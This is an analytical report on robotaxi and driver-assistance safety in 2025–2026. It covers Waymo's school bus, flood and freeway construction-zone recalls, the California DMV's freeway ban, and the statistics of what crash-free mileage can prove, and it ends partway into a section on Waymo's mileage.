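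*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 airbag crashes involving the company's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. It argued that crashes had grown faster than mileage. A shift toward driving away from highways explains little of the increase. Tesla's reports show that such driving rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between November 2025 and October 2026. Even if those miles were three times as risky as highway miles, the shift would raise the overall crash rate by only about 7%.

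In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by model and by whether the car was using FSD, Autopilot, cruise control alone or no automation. These figures would let the agency compare crash rates between these modes for the same model, although it would still have to account for differences in roads and drivers. Tesla may ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

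## Waymo, school buses and flooded roads

Tesla leaves most of the limits on its driver assistance to the driver, whereas Waymo sets its robotaxis' limits itself. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses, and the company changed the software, but this did not end the problem. After one of its cars drove into deep water in April 2026, Waymo restricted where and when the fleet could drive, but this did not end the problem with flooded roads either.

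### Why the cars set off too early

A school bus that is loading or unloading children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on while the signals were still active.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include city buses and school buses. For example, a robotaxi blocking a city bus that is waiting to pull out should move out of the way. The feature already existed, but it began to cause problems around school buses with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

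The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. In these cases, the feature for making way for such vehicles overrode the requirement to wait for the bus. Because the problem came from a combination of features, a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed it.

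Waymo's fix made its cars prioritize waiting for the school bus over clearing the way. The same update improved other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses.

### From field monitoring to recall

The recall report also shows how Waymo handles a safety problem internally. The table sets its steps beside what was happening outside the company.

| Date in 2025 | Inside Waymo | Outside Waymo |
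|---|---|---|
| September 22 | Field monitoring picks up the first known event | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| October | Engineers find the cause and write a fix | NHTSA opens an investigation on October 17 |
| October 30 | The Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix early | |
| November 5 to 17 | The update reaches the fleet in stages | Cameras on Austin's school buses record more violations |
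| November 20 to 24 | | Austin's school district asks for time limits, and NHTSA asks Waymo about them |
| December 2 | The Safety Board decides on a recall | |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall | |

Waymo reviews how its cars behave in service, a process called field monitoring. On September 22 it detected a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it, although nobody had issued a ticket. Waymo later determined that this was the first known case of the fault. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events.

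The Field Safety Committee deals with problems in cars already on the road. It decided to release the fix as a "hotfix", without waiting for the next regular update, and began analyzing how risky the behavior was. The committee can also impose operating restrictions, as it did for freeway driving in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The Safety Board decides whether a problem calls for a recall. When it met on December 2, all 3,067 affected driving systems had been running the new software for at least 15 days.

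The rollout ended 56 days after the first known event. Waymo's report mentions no limit on hours or routes during that time.

Outside pressure was building throughout this seemingly internal process. An Atlanta television station had aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The incident prompted NHTSA's investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came from a side street, stopped, and steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that this had very likely happened before.

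Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Driving past signals that are out of view is a different problem from detecting them and proceeding anyway. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day as the first event in Waymo's timeline, but the descriptions differ enough that the two may be separate cases.

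Eight days before the Safety Board's decision, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall for its fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had finished installing the fix a week before the email without announcing a recall. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that NHTSA prompted the recall.

### Austin asks for time limits

The Austin Independent School District's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. The cameras recorded 19 Waymo violations between the first day of school, August 19, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

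Waymo attributed only 12 tickets to the recalled fault, the earliest from September 25, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not linked to it. The district's count also began about a month before the faulty software was in wide use. Waymo's engineers had been investigating an increase in cars passing school buses, which suggests that cars had sometimes passed them before the increase.

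On November 5, Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. The district replied on November 20 that there had been five more violations since then. It demanded that Waymo stop running its automated cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to the trade magazine School Transportation News. Quartz reported that the district wanted these limits to stay until Waymo completed more thorough updates.

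The district's lawyer wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", but that was not yet clear, because some of the cars may not have had the new software. The rollout only began on November 5, and the last violation in the district's count came three days before the rollout ended. Waymo had created this confusion by telling the district that the updates were already in place.

The limits requested in the letter covered all of Waymo's automated vehicles for eight hours and ten minutes a day, including both rush hours. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025), described the request as a halt "around schools", which would have been much narrower.

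Waymo refused to suspend service. At a meeting in November, it initially rejected the district's view that the cars threatened students, Texas Tribune (2026) reported. It declined again when it announced the recall in December, and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

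None of the authorities could impose the time limits. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, but the agency does not control operating hours. The Texas DMV had no rules for autonomous vehicles until February 2026. The district could mail Waymo a $300 ticket for each violation. By March 2026 it had issued 25 tickets, or $7,500 at that rate, and Waymo had paid them on time.

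### Violations after the update

Community Impact (2025) reported that the district's count stood at 20 on December 11. The best-documented later case happened in January, and the recalled fault does not seem to have caused it.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on East Oltorf Street in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

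Here the car had stopped and waited, as Waymo intended, until a person gave it the wrong answer. A software update that reorders the car's priorities can't prevent this kind of mistake. A time limit would have prevented it, because the incident happened at 7:55 a.m., during the hours when Austin had asked Waymo to stay off the road.

NHTSA had identified the possible weakness before the Oltorf Street incident. On December 3, it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what part remote assistants played around school buses and how they decided that a car could proceed. It also asked which internal processes could lead the company to ground its fleet or change the ODD. The answers were due on January 20, eight days after the incident.

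Another violation followed on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened an investigation that month and later added an incident from March 25, the radio station Talk1370 reported. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the board may not determine a probable cause until 2027 or early 2028.

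Still, the update probably helped. Austin recorded 19 violations in the 12 weeks to mid-November, or about 1.5 a week. It then issued six more tickets in roughly 16 weeks, or fewer than 0.4 a week. Even leaving out two weeks of winter vacation, the weekly rate fell by more than 70%. We can't be sure how much of that drop came from the update, because we don't know how often Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in either period. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December.

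Federal figures appear to show the opposite. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, and the query could lead to another recall.

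Both sets of figures may be right. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the following period lasted almost a year, so a lower rate could still produce more incidents. NHTSA is also counting different things. The news site Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the agency lists only eight citations from the Austin district, and that both Waymo's count and the total are confidential.

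Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without being ticketed, as happened in the first case Waymo identified.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. On Oltorf Street, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Austin has reported thousands of such violations in a school year, and officials say human drivers commit the vast majority, according to School Bus Fleet. The Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall.

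The totals can't show whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, as Waymo claims, because human drivers vastly outnumber Waymo's cars and Waymo does not appear to have published a rate per stopped bus. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision, but there were too few incidents for that to establish that the risk was low.

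A faulty software release can change how thousands of cars behave within weeks, whereas a careless human driver controls only one car. Shared software also makes a fleet easier to correct. Waymo could update every affected car in 12 days, while Austin can only deter human drivers one at a time, with tickets.

### Deep water in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Waymo's recall report lists no other incident, but another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city about two weeks earlier, according to *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026). In September 2025, Waymo cars with passengers aboard got stuck during a storm in Phoenix, and Waymo paused service there for three days, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause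 May Be Its Longest to Date*.

The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault did not come from one recent release. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) quotes Waymo as calling the problem an "area of improvement". The Next Web later reported that the software had no rule to stop the car for water in its path. If that is right, engineers couldn't fix the fault by restoring an earlier behavior. The car would need a way to judge which water it could safely cross, or it would stop at every large puddle.

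Waymo's only interim remedy was the restriction it imposed on faster roads on April 20, which narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation". NHTSA recorded the restriction but still wanted a final remedy. Its May 11 letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marks the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires an amended report. Because Waymo had described the restriction as temporary, the letter doesn't settle whether a permanently smaller operational design domain (ODD) could count as a full remedy. As of early December 2026, neither an amended report nor a final remedy appears to be public.

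### The storm in Atlanta

On May 20, one month after Waymo introduced the restriction, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said it had to recover only this car, while "a handful" of others were delayed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026).

Rachael Knudsen, one of the paper's videographers, was riding in a Waymo that got stuck in water three times. It first pulled over into a flooded church parking lot, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stalled for several minutes and got out by itself. Finally, it chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge, although cars in the other lane were getting through. The trip should have taken 20 minutes but took two and a half hours.

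Waymo explained that the flooding came before any flash flood alert from the National Weather Service. It said it monitored other signals besides these alerts, but evidently those had not kept its cars away either. A weather-based restriction lowers exposure only if Waymo recognizes the danger before its cars reach it. A burst water main can flood a road without any weather warning. The paper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a burst main, and the company did not answer.

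The recall also covered only faster roads. Knudsen's car first got into trouble in a parking lot, where even a perfect restriction on faster roads would not have stopped it from driving.

After the storm, Waymo fell back on a much blunter restriction and stopped service in whole cities.

| City | Length of pause | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | From April 20 until at least May 21 | Car swept into the creek |
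| Atlanta | About a week, until May 27 | Cars stuck in the storm of May 20 |
| Austin, Dallas and Houston | Under way on May 21, over by late May | Severe weather |

San Antonio was the city most affected. Waymo had begun service there only in February, with dozens of cars in an area of 60 square miles. In early May the company was expected to return within days, and by May 13 its cars were back on the road, but without passengers, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Service was still suspended on May 21, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

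Waymo used part of the San Antonio pause for test drives with trained specialists aboard. AJC (2026) reported that by the end of May, rider service had resumed in every city where Waymo had paused it. Waymo did not say what results had convinced it the cars were ready. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return to Atlanta premature and wanted companies to show first that their cars could drive safely in bad weather. Waymo said it would pause service again if the weather required it.

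### Why software for one and a restriction for the other

The simplest explanation is that Waymo had a fix for the school bus problem but not for the floods. Its engineers had traced the bus problem to a specific software change and could correct it within weeks. Handling floods required an ability the cars apparently lacked.

This fits the remedies Waymo chose, but it doesn't explain what happened while the company was working on them. In April, Waymo restricted its fleet on the day of the incident, before it had a fix. The previous fall, it knew the cause of the bus problem by October 30 at the latest, but the repaired software did not reach the last car until November 17. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road during school hours for those 18 days. In January, after a remote assistant's mistake showed that the update was not enough, Waymo still does not appear to have adopted the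 limits Austin wanted.

The amount of service time lost may partly explain the difference. The flood restriction applied only to certain roads in certain weather, while Austin wanted Waymo to suspend service for a third of every school day. But Waymo also shut down in San Antonio for at least 31 days, losing as many hours as it would have in about 90 school days under Austin's proposed limits. San Antonio was a small, new market, though, while Austin was a larger one, where Waymo served 140 square miles by January.

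Waymo's view of the danger probably mattered more. It believed its cars were already safer than human drivers around school buses, and no car had hit anyone in those incidents. In San Antonio, it had lost a car in a creek, and a passenger could have been inside. But the possible harm in the school bus incidents was at least as great, because the people at risk were children crossing the road.

If the aim was to reduce exposure, school buses were a better candidate for a restriction than flooded roads. A weather control can miss a sudden flood, as it did in Atlanta, but school hours are known months in advance. A car parked during those hours can't pass a school bus, whether the mistake would have come from its software or from a remote agent in Michigan.

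## Waymo on freeways, 2025 to 2026

Waymo refused to take its cars off Austin's streets during school hours, but it restricted their freeway driving three times in 2026, each time after cars had driven into lanes or ramps that road crews had closed. In November the California DMV acted before Waymo did, imposing partial restrictions under a power it had held for less than seven months.

| Date | Change | Who decided |
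|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Freeway rides open to the public | Waymo |
| April 2026 | Temporary limits on freeway driving after incidents in Phoenix | Waymo |
| May 19, 2026 | Freeway rides stop | Waymo |
| From June 25, 2026 | Freeway driving resumes with new software | Waymo |
| November 11, 2026 | Driverless Waymo cars barred from California's freeways | California DMV |
| By November 17, 2026 | Freeway rides stop in all other markets | Waymo |

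### How the freeways opened

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (James, 2025, *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time*). The service started in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). A year later it also covered Miami and Austin.

Waymo seems to have needed no new permission from the California DMV to carry passengers on freeways. The department's March 2025 list already allowed Waymo's driverless cars to travel at all speeds, with no limit on road type. Waymo had chosen to keep passengers off freeways, and it decided when to start taking them there.

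Waymo mostly offered its experience as evidence. Paoletto reported that a Waymo spokesperson told the press the cars had driven on California's freeways for years before public rides began. The company also says it expands in steps, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads.

Years of driving are good evidence of how a car handles everyday events, such as merging traffic, but weaker evidence of how it handles a ramp closed for one night. A car could cover a lot of freeway without meeting such a closure, and if a specialist is at the wheel, they may take over before the car completes a mistake. The number of closures the cars had met, and how often they had handled them without help, would have been more useful, but Waymo does not appear to have published these figures.

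### Ramps in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

On April 11, 2026, about five months after public freeway rides began, a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognize signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into a construction zone. This was the first such event in Waymo's recall report. Five more Waymo cars did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee considered the six events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving. Also on April 20, another Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio.

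The restriction was to last until Waymo had made "operational mitigations", including better awareness of freeway closures. NHTSA's copy of the report does not state whether the restriction covered only Phoenix, when it ended, or why nine days passed between the first event and the committee's meeting. A restriction after April 11 might have prevented the other five events, although one car missing a sign is a much weaker reason to act than six cars doing so.

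The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so in principle Waymo could have put them on the cars' maps. On May 18, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in a different way, by driving between the cones from an adjacent freeway lane. Warning cars about closed ramps would not necessarily have kept these cars out.

In one of that month's incidents, a couple in San Francisco were riding in a Waymo when it unexpectedly got onto a freeway and sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

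On May 19, the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. The pause covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The committee based its decision on the seven cars "and other events", so the 13 incursions in the report are not a complete count.

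Waymo left the report's space for the cause blank, as it had in the flood recall, but its description of the defect gives two:

- The car did not recognize the construction zone.
- The car gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The first is a failure of perception, but the second can happen even if the car detects every cone. If a truck drifts toward the car's lane and a crew has closed the lane on the other side, software that prioritizes avoiding the truck may treat the empty lane as a good place to go. Waymo's school bus fault also came from misplaced priorities in the software.

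The Safety Board, which decides on recalls, discussed the problem on June 1 and asked for more information. On June 8 it decided on a recall, and NHTSA's acknowledgment gives June 12 as the date of Waymo's report. Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 Waymo driving systems then capable of driverless freeway travel. It applied to systems produced since March 2022, so the freeway problem, like the flood problem, did not come from a single recent release.

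### What Waymo changed before the return

The June 17 version of the recall report describes the remedy in one vague sentence about software improvements and "additional operational protocols". It adds that newly produced cars were operating under the latest "scope of operation", meaning under the restriction, according to NHTSA. The amended version of July 2 instead states that new cars receive the latest software. By then, at least on paper, Waymo had replaced the operating restriction with a software remedy.

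The amended report lists six changes. The right-hand column gives what each could be expected to do.

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Fewer cars enter |
| Higher priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | Fewer cars enter |
| Operational changes to identify planned construction zones and avoid entering them | Fewer cars enter |
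| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | Less danger once inside |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone | Less danger once inside |
| More help from remote assistants after a car has entered | Less danger once inside |

Half of the remedy deals with cars that have already entered a closed area, so Waymo evidently did not expect to keep every car out. A later incursion would therefore not prove that the whole remedy had failed, since a car that enters a closed lane, slows down and calls for help is much less dangerous than one that continues at freeway speed. Waymo has not said publicly which the cars did in the fall.

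Waymo began installing the software on June 16, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by June 29. It began returning to freeways on June 25, after 37 days away. Some cars had not yet received the update, but Waymo may have sent only updated cars there.

MyNewsLA dates the return to late July instead. Both dates may be right, because the recall report states only that Waymo "began to resume" freeway driving on June 25. It may have started with a few cars, in one city or without public riders. The difference matters for judging the remedy, because a slow return would mean the cars met fewer closures over the summer.

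Waymo imposed the restriction itself and later lifted it. Federal recall procedure did not require the company to get approval before returning to freeways, and the recall report contains no test results.

Waymo was also getting permission to serve a larger area. The DMV had approved that area for Waymo's commercial service in November 2025. To carry passengers there, Waymo then asked the state utilities commission to approve a passenger safety plan, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The plan is dated January 2026, before the first Phoenix incursion. The commission approved it on August 14, about seven weeks after the freeway return began (CPUC, 2026). A larger area makes freeways more valuable to Waymo, because trips between distant suburbs take much longer without them.

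### Closed lanes again

Waymo's next recall report lists eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. According to Wilkins, who quotes the report, the company issued an update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars entered lanes that a construction crew had marked off with cones.

The first of these incursions came 98 days after the return began. The June remedy may have worked for three months before something changed. Waymo had new vehicles on the road by then, and the later recall includes its sixth-generation driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. Its freeway service had apparently also expanded to Austin, which was not among the cities in the May pause.

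But the remedy may never have worked well. If Waymo returned gradually, its cars may have met few closures before the fall. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many closures the cars passed each month.

The stated purpose of the November 6 update was to reduce exposure. Waymo was trying to keep its cars away from closures while leaving the rest of the freeway network open, much as it had done with flooded roads in April. The storm in Atlanta had shown the weakness of that approach a month after Waymo introduced it for flooded roads, and the same weakness appeared on freeways within days of the update.

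Press reports differ on when the three cars entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) relies on the recall report, which puts a three-car event on November 9. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, from Tuesday, November 17, places the Burlingame incident "last week", which fits November 9 but not November 5.

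November 9, three days after the update, is therefore the more likely date. An incident on November 5 would have come a day before the update, so it could not have been evidence of whether the update worked. Even if Potter is right about Burlingame, the recall report lists three incursions after the update.

Another of the DMV's reasons was an encounter with the California Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop traffic in all the lanes behind them. A Waymo tried to get past, and Rivers reported that it moved briefly onto the shoulder until police blocked its way. According to Potter, video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Both writers place the encounter one day after the Burlingame incident, so it probably happened on November 10.

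A traffic break has no cones or closure signs, so better recognition of construction zones would not enable a car to recognize one. The car has to interpret a patrol car moving slowly across the road as an instruction to all traffic behind it.

### A ban on one type of road

On November 11, the DMV modified Waymo's permits to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state, for both commercial service and testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, and it can test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

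The department could order this only because of the rules it had adopted in April. As the California State Assembly briefing sets them out, the DMV can now

- reduce the number of cars a company runs each day, in an area the department chooses or in any part of the ODD,
- shrink the ODD itself, for example by area, road type or weather,
- cut the hours of operation, and
- require a test driver or support staff in the car under certain conditions.

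The department can also devise restrictions that aren't on this list. It restricted Waymo by road type but didn't restrict supervised testing, so in effect it required a person on board for any freeway driving.

Halving the fleet would have reduced the number of cars making the mistake but would not have corrected it. Limiting the hours might have worked if the closures had all happened at night, but the public accounts do not give the times. A rule to avoid known construction zones would have resembled the measure Waymo had tried five days before the order. Most freeway miles have no construction on a given day, so banning all freeway driving was a blunt response, but the narrower measure had just failed.

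The ban was still much lighter than a suspension. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week nationwide, and its California service continued on surface streets. Under the old rules, the department would have had to either ask Waymo to leave the freeways or shut down its driverless service statewide.

A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the events of May 18. This could mean that the department had already restricted Waymo in the spring, only weeks after gaining the power to do so, or it could equally refer to Waymo's own freeway pause. The DMV does not appear to have published an order from then, and no press account gives the terms of one. If there was one, the public does not know what evidence persuaded the department to lift it.

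The November order was not public at first either. It took effect on a Wednesday, and the DMV announced it the following Tuesday.

### The nationwide pause and two more recalls

The DMV has authority only within its state, but Waymo uses much the same software everywhere. By November 17, the company had also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. According to Potter, this came days after the DMV's finding. In May, by contrast, Waymo had restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes.

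Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One of them, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Wilkins quotes the report as describing a fault in recognizing and avoiding these lanes, so part of the defect sounds very similar to the one Waymo had reported fixing in June. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways altogether.

The other recall, which followed a collision, concerns intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that before the collision, a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers's article describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, which suggests that the car stopped obeying the officer once it could no longer see them. Waymo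 finished correcting this with a software update on November 6, 13 days before it filed the recall, and did not restrict where the cars could drive.

The hand-signal recall probably does not cover the encounter on Interstate 280, because Waymo says the fault occurs at intersections. It is also unclear whether the closed-lane recall covers a traffic break.

Press accounts also differ on how many vehicles the closed-lane recall covered. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently Waymo's entire driverless fleet, and Wilkins gives more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which somebody probably copied from the June recall, where the number is the same. Five months' growth and the addition of the sixth-generation cars could plausibly explain the difference of 617 between the June figure and Rivers's.

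### Imminent hazard or isolated incidents

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment in them. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. Potter quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

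These statements are compatible, because the DMV was describing a risk and Waymo was describing an outcome. The outcome is only weak evidence about the risk. With no collisions in 11 incursions, the chance of a collision in each one could still be as high as about 24%, at the 95% confidence level. Even that limit is too low, because the calculation treats the incursions as independent, and three of them happened together.

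The possible harm is also severe. A car traveling at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. A road worker's only protection is the closure, and its cones and signs work only if drivers obey them. Waymo often cites its low overall crash rate, but that rate covers all kinds of driving, so it is a poor measure of the danger when a car enters a lane where people are working on foot.

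Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days to November 9, or about once every four days, so the incidents may not seem isolated to the people responsible for road crews. An individual passenger, however, would be very unlikely to experience one. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so there was fewer than one incursion for every 260,000 rides of all kinds, although the rate per freeway ride must be higher.

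The incursions also came in batches. The two closed-lane recall reports list 24 incursions, 15 of them on three days: five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Human drivers make such mistakes independently of one another, but cars with the same software can all misread the same row of cones. If the cars in a batch were at the same site, Waymo could have prevented most of that batch by closing that stretch of freeway to the fleet immediately after the first incursion.

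"Imminent" is the harder part of the DMV's finding to defend, because nobody could say that a particular worker was about to be hit. The argument for the word is that Waymo's cars were still on the freeways, road crews were still closing lanes, and the most recent attempt to keep the cars away from the crews had failed. Another incursion within days was likely, even if a collision was not. Waymo's interim remedy was to stop driving on freeways everywhere, which suggests that the problem was not minor.

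No car hit anything, so crash reports would have shown little of this. The DMV acted on a handful of highly visible incidents. Waymo's monitoring produced a fuller count, which the public learned of through the recall filed eight days after the order.

### What Waymo must show to return

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data to the DMV showing that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD, MyNewsLA reported. The restriction will stay if the DMV finds remaining deficiencies or receives new information that freeway driving is still an imminent hazard.

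These conditions cover much more than the defect in the closed-lane recall. Waymo could complete the federal remedy and still not satisfy California, for example if its cars avoided closed lanes but did not stay behind a traffic break. In June, Waymo alone decided whether it was ready to return to the freeways, but this time, at least in California, the state will judge the evidence.

Waymo's driverless fleet had 11 known incursions in 40 days. At that rate, we would expect about three in the next 11 days of normal service, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. So 11 days without an incursion, with the full fleet in service, would be fairly good evidence of an improvement, though somewhat more days would be needed if we allow for incursions happening in batches. But the full fleet can't go on California's freeways until the DMV lifts the restriction. Test cars doing one-fiftieth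 as much freeway driving would need about a year and a half to provide the same evidence.

Waymo can gain experience with construction closures faster by seeking them out rather than waiting for them. Test cars can drive past the same construction site all night, and engineers can build mock closures on a track. The useful figure is the number of closures the cars handle correctly, including ones with missing cones, misleading lane markings or a hazard in the next lane.

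Test specialists complicate the results because a responsible specialist will take the wheel before the car drives among road workers. Waymo then has to estimate what the car would have done, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on how realistic the simulation is. The DMV stopped collecting disengagement reports partly because takeovers are hard to interpret, but it will need to interpret some of them if it wants to judge Waymo's progress from supervised driving.

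As of early December 2026, the closed-lane recall had no final remedy, and the DMV had given no timeline for its review. No state order appears to keep Waymo off freeways in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, so Waymo could return to them while California is still examining the company's data.

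## How field data is used to justify wider conditions

A company that wants its autonomous vehicles to drive at night, in rain or on a new type of road has to argue from the miles they have already driven. It usually starts by citing a good safety record. How much that record proves depends on how many miles it covers and whether they were driven in conditions similar to the new ones.

### What a clean record proves

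Suppose a system has driven n miles without a particular kind of event, such as an injury crash. Call its true rate r events per mile, which nobody knows. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution with an average of rn. The chance of seeing no events is then

P(0) = e^(−rn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

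e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After n clean miles, we can therefore rule out rates above about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. The table applies the formula to California's 2026 mileage requirements.

| Requirement | Test miles | Rates that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Amending a permit for an ordinary-sized vehicle | 25,000 | Above one event per 8,300 miles |
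| Each test phase for an ordinary-sized vehicle | 50,000 | Above one per 16,700 miles |
| Amending a permit for a heavy truck | 250,000 | Above one per 83,000 miles |
| Each test phase for a heavy truck | 500,000 | Above one per 167,000 miles |

American vehicles were in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, or one every 300,000 miles, according to national figures on Waymo's safety data page. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 19% chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash. Even 500,000 miles without one would be consistent with a crash rate nearly twice the average.

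The California DMV based its mileage thresholds on past testing, not on a target crash rate. According to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the 50,000-mile threshold reflects the test records of companies that had already won driverless permits, and the 500,000-mile threshold reflects truck testing in other states. The department calls these figures minimums and promises not to rely on them alone. They are more useful for finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that appears on average once every 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles.

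Deaths are much rarer. Human drivers average 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate is no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* takes from RAND. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need more than 12 years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound on the rate after one death is 4.74/n, where n is the number of miles driven.

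All this would show only that the system was no worse than human drivers. Showing that it caused 20% fewer deaths would take roughly 5 billion miles of driving, because a small difference is hard to distinguish from chance. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same and that future miles will be like past ones. A software update may change the system, and an expansion changes the operating conditions by design.

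### Waymo's 271 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash count with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance.

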